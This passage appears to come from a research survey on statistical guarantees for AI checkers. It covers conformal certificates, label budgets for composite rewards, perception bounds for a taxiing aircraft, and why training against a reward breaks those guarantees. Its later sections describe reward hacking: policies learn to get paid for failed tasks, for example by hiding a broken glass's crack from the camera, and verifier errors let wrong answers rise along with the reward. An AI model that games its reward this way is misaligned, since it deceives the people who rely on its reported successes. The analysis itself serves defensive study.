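Balaji then tested certificates on real outputs. Seven open-weight models with 0.8 to 8 billion parameters solved grade-school mathematics problems, with accuracies from 33% to 91%. Three checkers scored each model's reasoning. One used the probabilities of the model's words, and the other two used its internal activations. This gave 21 model-checker pairs, each with 67 to 158 calibration problems.

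The target was lenient. It was set at three quarters of each model's overall error rate, which allowed 48% of accepted answers to be wrong for the weakest model. Even so, in 15 of the 21 pairs, the standard procedure issued a certificate for at most 10% of calibration sets. At a fixed target of 5%, every checker accepted fewer than 0.1% of answers on average.

Much of the loss came from splitting δ among 20 thresholds. Testing thresholds in order from the strictest avoids the split, but the first one accepts too few cases to pass, so the procedure stops there. Balaji's improved version, called FS-floor, works as follows:

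1. Fix the list of thresholds using the training data, before looking at any calibration labels.
2. Skip every threshold expected to accept fewer cases than a chosen multiple of the minimum. A simulation based on the training data picks the multiple, from 1 to 4.
3. Test the remaining thresholds in order, each at the full δ, and stop at the first that fails.
4. Use the last threshold that passed, or accept nothing if none did.

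Collecting a multiple of the minimum number of labels lets the test tolerate a few errors, whereas a test with exactly the minimum fails after a single error.

FS-floor accepted more answers than the standard procedure for all 21 pairs. At the lenient target, the average share of answers accepted rose from 5% to 16%, and the share of calibration sets that produced a certificate rose from 10% to 28%. However, more of the certificates can be wrong. In the simulated settings where FS-floor issued a certificate at least 40% of the time, 6% to 11% of its certificates were wrong, compared with 0.3% to 2% for the standard procedure, which issued fewer. FS-floor accepts more answers with the same labels because it uses more of the permitted 10% failure probability, but the checker still accepts nothing for most calibration sets.

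More labels help only if the checker is good. Balaji measures a checker's quality by the probability that it scores a right answer higher than a wrong one, where 50% is chance. In a simulation with an overall error rate of 16% and a target of 12%, a checker at 76% usually got a certificate with about 200 labelled problems and accepted half of all answers with about 500. A checker at 66% accepted fewer than half even with 3,000 labelled problems.

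### The gap between the error rate and the target

Priye and colleagues calculated how many accepted cases must be labeled for an 80% chance of certifying, with 95% confidence, that the error rate is at most 10%. If the true error rate is 5%, 179 cases are needed. Certifying 50 groups at once, such as 50 software tools that an agent can call, requires 450 cases per group, and certifying 500 groups requires 600 per group. But if the true error rate is 9%, certifying 50 groups requires 13,407 cases per group. Lowering a detector's error rate can therefore save far more labels than improving the statistical procedure.

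When the checker has to reject bad outputs to meet its target, it also has to decline a minimum share of cases. *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?* (2026) derives this limit. For yes/no errors with an overall rate μ above the target α, the share declined is at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α).

The limit is the decline rate of a checker that declines only wrong outputs, and more labels can't lower it. The smallest judge in the SCOPE tests was wrong on 26.9% of MT-Bench comparisons, so it had to decline at least 19% of them to reach a 10% error rate. SCOPE declined 75%, mostly because the uncertainty score didn't separate right verdicts from wrong ones well enough.

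Clustered labels, like the frames of one episode, carry less information than the same number of independent labels. Gurram (2026), in *Valid Per-Field Selective Risk Control for Document Extraction*, analysed 13,859 values that a language model had read from 800 receipts. Errors on the same receipt tend to occur together, which roughly halved the effective number of labels. At a 10% error target, 17.1% of values were certified when all values were treated as independent, but only 6.0% when each receipt was treated as one example. The second version limits the average error per receipt, which is a slightly different quantity. Ten rubric verdicts on each of 30 answers likewise shouldn't be counted as 300 independent labels.

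### A label budget for several predicates

A composite reward needs a bound for each of its *K* predicates. Splitting the confidence among them requires few extra labels, but splitting the permitted error requires many more, because the number of labels is roughly inversely proportional to the permitted error rate. The table applies the formula to an "and" rule at 95% confidence. All figures are numbers of labelled negatives, and the first three numerical columns assume no false positives.

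| Predicates (*K*) | Per predicate, if each may have a 5% rate | Per predicate, if the whole rule may have a 5% rate | Total for the whole rule | Per predicate, if each true rate is half its share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 59 | 59 | 59 | 361 |
| 3 | 80 | 244 | 732 | about 1,600 |
| 10 | 104 | 1,058 | 10,580 | about 7,200 |

Going from one predicate to ten raises the requirement in the first column by three quarters. In the second column, where each predicate may contribute only 0.5%, the requirement per predicate rises 18-fold. Every predicate needs its own negatives, so the total rises about 180-fold. The last column is more realistic because it allows for some false positives and each predicate has an 80% chance of passing. Ten predicates then need about 72,000 labelled negatives in total.

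An answer that fails several rubric items supplies a negative for each of them. If a fifth of answers fail each item, about 5,300 fully labelled answers would provide roughly 1,058 negatives for each of the ten items. Using the same answers for several items doesn't repeat the clustering mistake, because each item has its own count and the union bound holds even when errors on different items are related.

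Calibrating the whole rule as one detector takes only 59 failed runs, none of them falsely rewarded, however many predicates the rule has. For a ten-item rubric, a bound that still holds when the mix of failures changes requires about 10,500 more labels.

The developer can also split the permitted error unevenly, as long as they fix the split before seeing the calibration data. In the kitchen example, broken glasses are harder to photograph than open drawers. Giving the glass detector 3 of the 5 percentage points and the other two detectors 1 point each lowers the number of broken glasses needed from 244 to 135, while the other two detectors need 408 negatives each. Priye and colleagues instead split the confidence unevenly. This raised the share of cases certified by an average of 3.8 percentage points when they knew the true error rates and 1.1 when they had to estimate them. Splitting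 the permitted error unevenly should usually save more labels, because the number of labels needed depends on the confidence only through a logarithm.

### A success threshold checked on 40 trajectories

Developers rarely use this kind of calculation to choose the number of labels. In *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, Kim (2026) calls the use of language models as evaluators ad hoc, usually justified by agreement rates and without a formal basis for study design.

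*VLAW* (Guo, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a robotics paper, illustrates how far a typical check falls short of a certificate. It trains a robot policy partly on trajectories generated by a world model, which predicts video of what would follow from the robot's actions. The world model generates 500 trajectories for each of five tasks, such as stacking blocks or wiping a whiteboard. A fine-tuned vision-language model then classifies each trajectory as a success or failure, and the policy learns to imitate those classified as successes.

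The judge accepted too many failed trajectories when asked for a plain yes or no. The team therefore accepted a trajectory only if the judge gave "yes" a probability above 0.8, and compared the two rules on 40 trajectories they labelled by hand. The yes-or-no rule accepted 8 of the 18 failures, and the threshold rule accepted 2. The threshold rule also accepted fewer of the 22 successes, 10 instead of 15.

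Two false positives among 18 failures is a rate of 11%, but the 95% upper bound is 31%. Even with no false positives, the bound would have been 15%. If all 40 trajectories had been failures and the judge had rejected every one, the bound would still have been 7%. For imitation, the share of accepted trajectories that failed is more relevant. It was 2 of 12, or 17%, with an upper bound of 44%.

The filter was still useful. After two rounds of training, the policy succeeded in 87% of real trials, compared with 75% for a policy trained only on real successes. Guo and colleagues don't claim a guarantee, and a policy can learn from imperfect labels. But this evidence doesn't justify treating the share of accepted trajectories as a success rate.

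The project had other labels it could have used. Each round included 250 real trials with recorded outcomes, and only the first round's went into training the judge. Based on the reported success rates, the second round contained about 64 failures. If the judge had rejected all of them, the bound would have been 4.6%, but it would have applied to real videos, not to those the world model generated.

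## Can bounds on perception error give a guarantee for the whole system?

When a machine acts on the output of its own detectors, an error also changes their later inputs. If an aircraft's heading estimate is wrong, for example, the aircraft steers the wrong way and takes its next camera image from a different place. A guarantee for the whole system therefore has to combine the detectors' error rates with a model of how the machine moves.

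A recurring test case is an experimental Boeing system that uses a camera to steer an aircraft along a taxiway. From each image, a neural network called TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading error. A simple controller then steers the aircraft straight, left or right. The system fails if the aircraft strays more than 8 metres from the line or turns more than 35 degrees away from it.

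### A confusion matrix in place of the camera

Nobody has a usable mathematical model of every image a taxiway camera might produce, so Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) replace the camera and the network together with a confusion matrix in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*. The matrix lists how often the network classifies each true state as each possible state. They sorted the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, then filled in the matrix from 11,108 labelled images. The table shows the part for the heading.

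| True heading | Images | Classified as straight | Classified as left | Classified as right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 7,035 | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 2,101 | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 1,972 | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

The matrix, the controller and a simple model of the aircraft's motion form a Markov chain, in which the probability of each next state depends only on the current state. A program called a model checker can compute the probability that the aircraft fails within a given number of steps.

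The published model is small enough to work through two steps by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. The network wrongly classifies the heading as left in 30.4% of images, and the controller usually responds by steering right. Once position errors are included, the aircraft turns right on the first step with probability 26.6%. It is now right of the line and heading right. If the network then outputs "left" for the heading (10.7%) and "centre" for the position (33.9%), the controller steers right again and the aircraft turns too far. One rarer combination has the same effect, and together they have a probability of 3.7%. The probability that the aircraft turns too far within two steps is therefore 0.266 × 0.037, or about 1%.

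Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the labelled images are independent draws from the distribution of images the camera will produce in each state, and that this distribution does not change over time. The chain also assumes that, once the true state is known, an error at one step does not change the probability of an error at the next. Glare from low sun could violate this assumption by affecting consecutive images. The chain gives the two heading errors above a joint probability of 0.304 × 0.107, or 3.3%, but if the same glare causes both, the probability could be as high as 10.7%.

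The same issue affects a safeguard they tested, which rejects images that produce patterns of network activity associated with large errors and has the system take another picture. About 82% of images passed, and accuracy on the heading rose from 70% to 76%. They calculated a probability of about one in a million that, over four steps, images would fail the check often enough to make the system abort. That calculation assumes retakes are independent, but a picture taken a moment later will probably have the same glare.

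The rates in the matrix are also estimates. Păsăreanu and colleagues used a second tool to turn the image counts into a confidence interval for the probability of failure. The tool could not get beyond four steps in two hours, while the calculation without intervals handled 30 steps in under a tenth of a second.

Even that result required leaving out every misclassification that never occurred in the data. One of these was classifying a left heading as right, which would make the controller steer further left. This error appeared in none of the 2,101 images, but its rate could still be as high as 0.14% at 95% confidence. Restoring the omitted errors changed the interval very little in a three-step test, but a rare error has many more chances to occur over a long run.

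### The worst case within confidence intervals

Another way to handle the uncertainty, which takes less computation, is to put an interval on every entry of the matrix and assume the worst case. *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy* (Peper, Miao and colleagues, 2025) uses Clopper–Pearson intervals. A model checker then finds the combination of rates within those intervals that makes failure most likely. This certifies a minimum probability of success for the whole system, at 95% confidence.

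For the taxiing aircraft, the intervals would be narrow. Four rates account for nearly all of the two-step failure probability, and setting each to the upper end of its 95% interval raises the total from about 1.0% to 1.2%.

Peper and colleagues tested the method on other systems. In the first, a simulated agent moves towards a waypoint whose location it can estimate only with noise. They divided the area into 576 tiles and collected 200 estimates with the agent in each tile. The guaranteed probability of success was 69% from the far corner and 84% from a start close to the waypoint. These guarantees are conservative, as every run in a later set succeeded although the guarantee was 58%.

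The guarantee is conservative in large part because the method treats every position within a tile as possible. In one comparison, halving the tile width raised the guaranteed probability from 3.6% to 99.98%. But smaller tiles need more labels, since each tile has its own row in the matrix.

The second system was mountain car, a standard exercise in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. A network estimated the car's position from noisy images. The guarantee was 99.91%, but it applied only to two starting points where the car was already near the top and moving fast. The paper gives no figure for a start at the bottom.

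In mountain car, the confidence that all the intervals hold at once could also be far below the stated 95%. The published procedure divides the permitted 5% chance of error among the possible readings within one tile, but not among the 1,008 tiles. Dividing it among the tiles as well would fix this but widen the intervals. For a reading that occurs once in a tile's 100 images, the upper limit would rise from 8.0% to 14.7%.

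### A shield built on conformal sets

The first two constructions calculate how safe an existing controller is. A shield intervenes instead, by removing risky actions before the agent can choose one. Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, build one for a simulated version of the taxiway:

1. For every state and action, compute the lowest achievable probability of failure within the next few steps, assuming that the agent knows its true state.
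2. Permit an action in a state only if this probability is at most λ.
3. Use conformal prediction to turn each camera image into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 95%.
4. Let the agent take only the actions that are permitted in every state in the set.

For example, if the set contains both "heading straight" and "heading left", the agent can't steer left, because an aircraft already heading left would turn too far. Sometimes no action is safe in every state of the set, so the agent has to stop or hand over to a person.

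Scarbro and colleagues prove a bound for an agent with perfect perception. If it starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, its probability of failing within *n* steps is at most

1 − (1 − λ)^*n*.

With λ at 1% and 30 steps, the bound is 26%. The risk grows this much even though the shield looks several steps ahead, because step 1 assumes the best possible actions from then on, while the agent can choose any permitted action and so can take a new 1% risk at every step. The bound can't be improved in general, since an agent whose only permitted action fails 1% of the time reaches it exactly. Keeping the total risk at 5% over 30 steps requires a λ of 0.17%.

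A λ that low wouldn't work on the simulated taxiway. The aircraft there carries out the chosen action 90% of the time and each of the other two actions 5% of the time. An aircraft that is already turned therefore has at least a 5% chance of turning too far on the next step, whatever the controller does. With a λ below 5%, the shield would permit no action in those states. The tests used values of 10%, 20% and 30%, and even at 10% the bound for 30 steps is 96%, which is nearly uninformative.

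With imperfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues aim for a weaker, local guarantee that the agent's chosen action has a risk of at most λ in the true state, with probability at least 1 − α, where 1 − α is the coverage of the conformal sets. This guarantee covers a single decision and assumes that afterwards perception is perfect and the agent takes the best available actions, so it does not bound the probability of failure over a whole run.

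Even the local guarantee has not been established, because the calibration images may not be exchangeable with those the agent will see. Scarbro and colleagues explain that the guarantee would follow easily if the calibration data came from the shielded agent itself. But the shield must be calibrated before it can be used, so the data have to come from an agent that takes random actions without a shield. In their experiment, they placed a simulated robot at random positions on the taxiway, but a shielded agent visits different states. They suggest repeatedly calibrating the shield, running the shielded agent and collecting new data, but they leave open whether this would establish the guarantee.

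In the experiments, raising the coverage from 95% to 99.5% made failures rarer but left the agent stuck more often, because larger sets contain more states that can rule out an action. At 95% coverage, the agent completed more runs than one whose shield used only the network's single best guess, but at higher coverage it completed fewer.

### Error rates that carry over to a new policy

The shield's 95% coverage is an average over all the states in the calibration data, so it may not hold when a new policy changes the mix of states. A confusion matrix avoids this problem because it has a separate row for each true state.

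Let μ(*s*) be the share of time that a policy spends in state *s*, and let *C*(*s*, *r*) be the probability that the network outputs *r* in that state. Then the network outputs *r* with overall frequency

Σ μ(*s*) *C*(*s*, *r*),

summed over all states. A change of policy changes μ. It leaves *C* alone, provided that the images within each state keep the same distribution.

The heading matrix shows how much accuracy depends on the policy. The network's accuracy was 70% on the labelled images. If a policy kept the aircraft heading left 70% of the time, straight 20% and right 10%, accuracy would be 86%. If the left and right percentages were swapped, it would be 59%. Both figures are weighted averages of the accuracies in the matrix's three rows, so calculating them requires no new images.

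For a composite reward, the "states" are the possible combinations of true and false predicates. The kitchen robot's three conditions have eight combinations, seven of which are failures. The developer can measure how often the robot is rewarded in each of the seven, and the highest rate is an upper limit on P(paid | failed) for any mix of failures. Establishing a limit of 5% with 95% confidence takes 97 failed runs of each kind, or 679 in total, with no false rewards. Bounding the three detectors separately takes slightly more labels, 732. The limit also holds if a detector makes more errors when another condition has failed. But the number of combinations doubles with each new predicate. A ten-item rubric has 1,023 ways to fail and would need about 198,000 labelled failures, compared with 10,580 labels for separate bounds.

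For a reward given once at the end of a run, the developer needs only these rates. To predict how often a new policy will be wrongly rewarded overall, or to cover a rule that depends on the whole episode, the developer also needs to know which states the policy visits. A motion model can provide this for an aircraft on a taxiway. There is usually no such model for a robot in a cluttered kitchen, so the developer has to run the new policy to estimate which states it visits.

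Separate rates would also give the shield a bound for whole runs. Suppose the conformal set misses the true state with probability at most α in every state. Until the first miss, the agent takes only actions that a shield with perfect perception would permit. The union bound then limits the probability of failure within *n* steps to

1 − (1 − λ)^*n* + *n*α,

as long as the conditions for the perfect-perception bound also hold. With λ and α both at 0.1%, the limit over 30 steps is 6%. Certifying that α in all 15 states of the taxiway at 95% confidence would take at least 5,700 images per state. The experiment had 825 calibration images in total, or about 55 per state, which could support an α of 10% at best. Over 30 steps, that gives no guarantee at all.

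### Error bounds for regions, and perception contracts

Position is continuous, so a developer may prefer to bound the size of the error instead of sorting positions into bands. A single bound has to be large enough to cover the places where the network does worst. *State-Dependent Conformal Perception Bounds for Neuro-Symbolic Verification of Autonomous Systems* (Waite, Geng and colleagues, 2025) splits the mountain car's track into regions and gives each its own bound.

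To set the error bound for a region, the method records the largest error in each run while the car is in that region and applies the usual ranking formula to these maxima. It divides the permitted 5% chance of exceeding a bound among the regions. A verification program then computes every position the car could reach if all errors stay within their bounds. With 95% confidence, the car's whole path stays within these positions.

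The table shows the widest range at any of 90 steps, on a track 1.8 units long.

| Error bound | Widest range of possible positions |
|---|---|
| One bound for the whole track | 0.939 |
| A different bound for each time step | 0.225 |
| Seven regions of equal size | 0.203 |
| Seven regions chosen by an optimiser | 0.115 |

In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) repeated the comparison with a better-tuned version of the time-based method. The time-based method's widest range fell to 0.177, so the region-based method's advantage was smaller but still clear. The regional error bounds held throughout 95.2% of 2,000 test runs, close to the 95% target. The region-based method took 256 hours to compute its tighter ranges, compared with 48 hours for the time-based method, because the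 program has to follow separate branches when the car could be in more than one region.

These bounds depend on the state, but they do not carry over to a new policy the way a confusion matrix does. Each bound covers the largest error during a run's whole stay in a region, and a policy that stays longer gives the network more chances to make a large error. Waite and colleagues therefore assume that the calibration runs come from the controller the guarantee covers, and they leave data from a different controller to future work.

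Given the true state, a perception contract limits the perception error tightly enough to prove that the controller keeps the system safe. The developer then checks on data whether the network stays within those limits. Sun, Yang and Mitra (2023), in *Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, use an inverse contract, which takes the network's or program's estimate and gives a set that should contain the true value with high probability.

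One experiment used predicted sets of possible positions to land a real quadcopter on a pad that it could locate only by camera. The true position fell outside the predicted set in less than 0.2% of test cases. The quadcopter landed safely with a controller that allowed for the whole set, but not with one that relied on the single estimate.

The direction of a contract matters when the policy changes. A contract that starts from the truth resembles a false positive rate, while an inverse contract resembles P(failed | paid), which depends on how often each state occurs. In the taxiway images, the heading was actually left in 46% of the cases that the network classified as left. Under the policy that heads left 70% of the time, the same network would be right in 90% of such cases. Sun and colleagues state their guarantee for independent samples from one joint distribution of states, true values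 and estimates, so a new policy can invalidate it even if the images of each state look the same as before.

### When the policy changes the images within a state

A confusion matrix stays valid only if the policy does not affect which images of a state the camera takes. A policy that moves a camera, or moves objects in front of one, can easily break this condition.

Suppose the crack is hidden from the kitchen robot's camera in 5% of the calibration images of broken glasses. The glass detector accepts 60% of those images as intact, but only 2% of the images in which the crack is visible, so its false positive rate is 4.9%. If a later policy leaves the glass with its crack facing away from the camera in 90% of cases, the rate rises to 54%. The detector is the same, and the glass is broken in every case. Only the mix of viewpoints has changed, and no row of the matrix distinguishes between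 viewpoints.

On the taxiway, the aircraft's position is divided into five bands across 16 metres, each about three metres wide on average. An aircraft near the edge of a band is easier to misclassify than one in the middle. A controller that keeps the aircraft near an edge could therefore raise the error rate without keeping it in that band any longer. Speed can have a similar effect if it blurs the image.

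A developer can restore the condition by splitting the state further, with one row for a visible crack and another for a hidden one. The higher of the two error rates then limits the error for any mix of viewpoints. In this example the limit would be 60%, which is correct but of little use as a guarantee, though the developer could conclude from it that a second camera is needed. Every split also multiplies the number of rows to label, and it helps only with differences that somebody has thought of.

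New data can reveal a change that nobody anticipated. Peper and colleagues check whether a matrix still applies by collecting fresh labelled readings and estimating, for each state, the probability that the new error rates lie inside the old intervals. They take the median of these probabilities over all states. In the waypoint task, this median was between 0.65 and 0.78 when nothing changed, and zero in all ten environments where they added a large bias to the readings. They left out smaller biases because they could not tell whether those fell outside the original model.

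The check uses the median because the lowest value over all states is unreliable when some states have few readings. But the median hardly moves when the error rate changes in only one state, so a policy that ends most of its runs in that state could have a far higher error rate than the matrix predicts and still pass.

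## Why does training against the reward break the guarantee?

The bounds so far assume that new runs resemble the calibration examples, but training makes them less alike. Suppose the developer certifies the kitchen robot's glass detector on broken glasses from the first policy, then trains the robot against the detector. Each update makes high-scoring runs more common, whether they score high because the glass is intact or because the detector missed a break. A growing share of the remaining failures may therefore be broken glasses that the detector classifies as intact.

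### The step that fails

The conformal proof uses exchangeability in one step, to show that a new score is equally likely to hold any rank among the calibration scores. Angelopoulos and Bates call this the crucial insight. It gave the pass probability of 3/301, or about 1%, for a threshold at the third-highest of 300 scores from broken glasses.

Now suppose the robot breaks the glass in 32 separate runs and only the run with the highest score counts. If all 332 scores are exchangeable, the chosen run fails to pass only when the three highest scores all belong to calibration runs. The probability of this is

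(300/332) × (299/331) × (298/330) = 73.7%.

The chosen run therefore passes with probability 26.3%. The detector, the threshold and the distribution of each single run are unchanged, but the highest of 32 scores is not equally likely to hold each rank.

The binomial argument fails at a different point, when the Clopper–Pearson bound's rate *p* is applied to failures that selection or training has favoured because of their scores. The bound still holds for failures of the starting policy, whatever happens later.

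Best-of-*n* selection keeps the highest-scoring of *n* outputs. Balaji points out that a certificate computed from unselected outputs gives no guarantee for outputs selected this way, and that calibrating on outputs selected by the same rule restores exchangeability. That works when the developer fixes the rule in advance. A training run has no fixed rule, because each update changes the policy that produces the next batch of outputs.

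### Three changes that training can cause

The first is a change in the share of runs that succeed. P(paid | failed) and the false positive rates stay the same if the failures look as they did before, as in the earlier example of a policy early in training. If the kitchen robot's success rate rises from 60% to 90%, the overall probability of false satisfaction falls from 2% to 0.5%, and P(failed | paid) falls from 3.6% to 0.6%.

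This change in the share of successes helps when training works and does harm when the task gets harder. Balaji applied the grade-school mathematics checkers, with the same thresholds, to other reasoning benchmarks. In 45 combinations of model, benchmark and checker, the model's overall error rate on the new benchmark was above the certified target. The error rate among accepted answers exceeded the target in 40 of those, but in none of the 27 combinations where the overall error rate was below the target. The new questions also looked different, so the share of successes was not the only thing that changed.

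The second change is in the images within the failure states. For example, more of the broken glasses may have the crack facing away from the camera. This can raise the false positive rate itself, and therefore all three probabilities. Error rates measured separately for each state remain valid when the mix of states changes, but not when the mix of images within a state changes.

Training can push in this direction because a false success earns the same reward as a real one. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) analyses this for language models that receive a reward of 1 when an automatic check accepts their answer. It assumes that the check accepts every correct answer and that training follows the exact gradient of the average reward. Let *p* be the share of answers that the check accepts and *q* the share of accepted answers that are wrong. The average reward is *p*,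 whatever *q* is, so *p* and *q* can rise together.

The odds that an accepted answer is wrong are *q*/(1 − *q*). Their logarithm changes at the rate

*p*(1 − *p*) × [(**h** − **g**)·(**g** − **r**) + *q*|**h** − **g**|²],

where **g**, **h** and **r** are the directions in parameter space that most increase the log-probability of correct, wrongly accepted and rejected answers. The second term is never negative. It reflects the pull that wrong answers exert on the gradient once the check accepts them, and it grows with their share. The first term can have either sign. It is positive when the changes that favour correct answers over rejected ones also favour wrongly accepted answers over correct ones. For example, if learning to write in a confident style helps a model produce correct answers but helps it even more to produce convincing wrong ones, *q* can rise along with the reward.

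Detecting this change requires labels from a source other than the reward record. Moya and colleagues prove that a log of prompts, answers, verdicts and gradients has the same distribution whether the accepted answers are all correct or some are wrong, because the verdicts are the same in both cases.

Third, the policy may come to depend on the calibration data. This happens if the developer uses those data to set the threshold in the reward, or compares several trained policies on the same labelled examples and keeps the one that looks best. The original certificate still holds for the starting policy, but the labels are no longer an independent test of the trained policy.

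*Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* (Lu, 2026) gives an extreme example. A hidden test contains one task, drawn at random from *N*. Candidate 1 can solve only task 1, candidate 2 only task 2, and so on. Any candidate fixed in advance passes with probability 1/*N*. But if a developer tries all *N* candidates on the same hidden test, one is certain to pass, although it solves only one task in *N*. Keeping the test secret doesn't help, because each rejection reveals something about it.

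If each candidate gets a freshly drawn task, every attempt passes with probability 1/*N*, regardless of the earlier results. The developer can then divide the permitted error among the attempts, as with repeated attempts to get a certificate.

### Feedback covariate shift

In statistics, covariate shift means that the distribution of inputs changes while the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Fannjiang, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction for the Design Problem*, study a version in which the labelled data themselves help to determine the new inputs. They call it feedback covariate shift and define it in three steps:

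1. Nature draws labelled examples independently from one distribution.
2. Those examples determine a new distribution of inputs, for instance through a model that someone fits to them and then optimises against.
3. A new input comes from the new distribution, and its label follows the same relation to the input as before.

Their main example is protein design. An engineer measures the brightness of some proteins, fits a model to the measurements, and then proposes a new protein that the model predicts to be brighter. The engineer's choice changes which protein the model is applied to, but not how bright any given protein is. Fannjiang and colleagues conclude that the scores of old and new examples are no longer exchangeable, because the new input depends on the old ones and comes from a different distribution.

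Splitting the data removes the first problem. If the developer fits the detector on one set of examples and keeps the calibration set out of the reward, the policy doesn't depend on the calibration set. But the inputs still come from a different distribution than the calibration examples, so the ordinary ranking argument still fails. Weighting the calibration examples can sometimes correct for the difference if the developer knows how much more likely each input has become.

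The third step is a reasonable assumption for many written answers. Whether an answer recommends a dosage depends on its text, and training the model that wrote it doesn't change that. The assumption is less safe for camera images. If a crack faces away from the camera, a broken glass and an intact one can produce the same image. A policy that hides more cracks makes it more likely that the glass in such an image is broken. So in the kitchen, the "input" has to be the complete run, including the parts the camera can't see.

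### How high the error rate can rise

Suppose 1% of the starting policy's runs are false satisfactions. The upper bound we can put on this rate after training depends on what we know about the new policy. Let π₀(*y*) be the probability of run *y* under the starting policy, π(*y*) its probability under the new one, and *F* the set of false satisfactions.

If no run becomes more than β times likelier, adding up the runs in *F* gives

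π(*F*) = Σ π(*y*) ≤ β Σ π₀(*y*) = β × 1%.

If β is 5, the rate is at most 5%. But the limit has to apply to complete runs, and small changes to individual actions compound. If the robot's surroundings respond to each action as they did before training, the likelihood ratio of a run is the product of the ratios for its actions. When each of 100 actions becomes 1.05 times as likely, the run becomes about 131 times as likely, and the bound no longer limits the rate.

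For a choice among 32 independent runs of the starting policy, there is a more direct argument. The chosen run can be a false satisfaction only if at least one of the 32 is, so the probability is at most

1 − 0.99³² = 27.5%.

This holds for every way of choosing. The worst case is a checker that always selects a false satisfaction when there is one, which makes the rate exactly 27.5%. The first bound gives a slightly weaker limit of 32%, because a particular run can be chosen only if it is among the 32, which makes it at most 32 times as likely.

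Developers more often measure the change in a policy by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy:

KL = Σ π(*y*) ln[π(*y*)/π₀(*y*)].

This is the average logarithm of the likelihood ratio over runs of the new policy, and its unit is the nat. To find the worst case for a given limit, the developer can sort all runs into two groups, false satisfactions and everything else. Merging runs into groups never increases the KL divergence, so a new rate *q* of false satisfaction must satisfy

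*q* ln(*q*/0.01) + (1 − *q*) ln[(1 − *q*)/0.99] ≤ KL.

For a limit of 2.5 nats, the largest *q* is about 68%. A policy reaches it by making every false satisfaction 68 times as likely and every other run about a third as likely. *Robust Validation* (Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) uses the same reduction to two outcomes to find conformal thresholds that remain valid for every shift within a chosen distance.

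Best-of-32 also stays within 2.5 nats, but its limit is 27.5%, far below 68%. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) prove in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL divergence of best-of-*n* from the starting policy is at most ln *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, which is 2.50 when *n* is 32.

KL divergence is an average, so limiting it doesn't cap any single likelihood ratio. Choosing among 32 runs can't make any run 68 times likelier. Raising the share of false satisfactions from 1% to 27.5% takes only 0.69 nats. Best-of-32 can use the other 1.8 nats only to favour higher-scoring runs among the false satisfactions and among the remaining runs, which doesn't change the rate. A policy limited only by its KL divergence can use all 2.5 nats to make false satisfactions more common.

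The table compares the two limits for a starting rate of 1%.

| Runs to choose from | Highest rate after any choice | KL limit for best-of-*n* (nats) | Highest rate if only the KL limit is known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.19 | 12% |
| 8 | 7.7% | 1.20 | 41% |
| 32 | 27.5% | 2.50 | 68% |
| 128 | 72.4% | 3.86 | 91% |

At 4.6 nats, the natural logarithm of 100, the worst case reaches 100%.

These bounds hold at once for every policy within the stated limit, so they also cover a policy that depends on the calibration data, as long as the starting rate is correct. By the same bounds, keeping the rate below 5% after any choice among 32 runs requires a starting rate of at most 0.16%. Certifying that with 95% confidence takes 1,869 labelled runs with no false satisfaction. If the only limit were 2.5 nats, the same 5% would require a starting rate of about 4 in 10²⁴, which nobody could establish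 by labelling runs.

### Guarantees that hold for every input

All of these bounds get worse as the policy moves away from the starting policy, because the original guarantee holds only on average over the starting policy's outputs. Some checks have a separate error bound for each wrong output, so their guarantee holds for any policy.

Lu's example is a standard randomised check of matrix multiplication. Someone supplies three square matrices *A*, *B* and *C* of zeros and ones and claims that *AB* = *C*, using arithmetic in which 1 + 1 = 0. Multiplying *A* by *B* takes a lot of work for large matrices, so the checker draws a random vector *v* of zeros and ones and compares *A*(*Bv*) with *Cv*, which needs only matrix-by-vector products. It does this twice with independently drawn vectors and accepts the claim only if *A*(*Bv*) = *Cv* both times.

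A correct product always passes. If the product is wrong, the matrix *AB* − *C* has a nonzero row *d*, and the comparison can agree only if *d*·*v* is 0. Flipping the bit of *v* at a fixed position where *d* has a 1 always changes *d*·*v* from 0 to 1 or back. The possible vectors therefore form pairs that differ only in that bit, and exactly one vector in each pair gives 0. So a wrong product passes one comparison with probability at most 1/2, and both with probability at most 1/4.

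The probability comes from the random vectors the checker draws after the answer is fixed, so it doesn't depend on where the answer came from. However long a policy trained on this check, and even if it knew exactly how the check works, no wrong product would pass with probability above 1/4. For a reward based on this check, P(paid | failed) is therefore at most 1/4 for every policy. With 20 comparisons, it would be below one in a million.

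Like any bound on P(paid | failed), the guarantee doesn't limit P(failed | paid). It also applies only to a single submission. With only two comparisons per submission, an agent that submits 32 wrong products and keeps any that pass can succeed almost every time. With 20 comparisons, its chance of success is at most 3 in 100,000.

A language-model judge's certified false positive rate of 1% applies to wrong answers drawn at random from the calibration distribution. It gives no such guarantee for a particular wrong answer, which a judge with consistent verdicts will either always accept or always reject. If the judge always accepts one wrong answer, its false positive rate is 100% on a policy that always gives that answer.

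Calibration can easily miss such an answer. Suppose it makes up one in 1,000 of the starting policy's failures. A set of 300 calibration failures then has a 74% chance of missing it, and the judge can get a valid certificate of 1%. More labels would find this answer, but no finite sample can rule out a rarer one.

Running the judge several times doesn't solve the problem either, because if the judge accepts a wrong answer with probability 90%, a majority vote over many runs will almost always accept it. Lu notes that abstention has a similar weakness because it removes the cases in which a judge is unsure but leaves its confident mistakes. To match the matrix check, a developer would have to prove that the judge rejects every possible wrong answer with some minimum probability, and an error count over a sample can't prove that.

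### Penalties for leaving the starting policy

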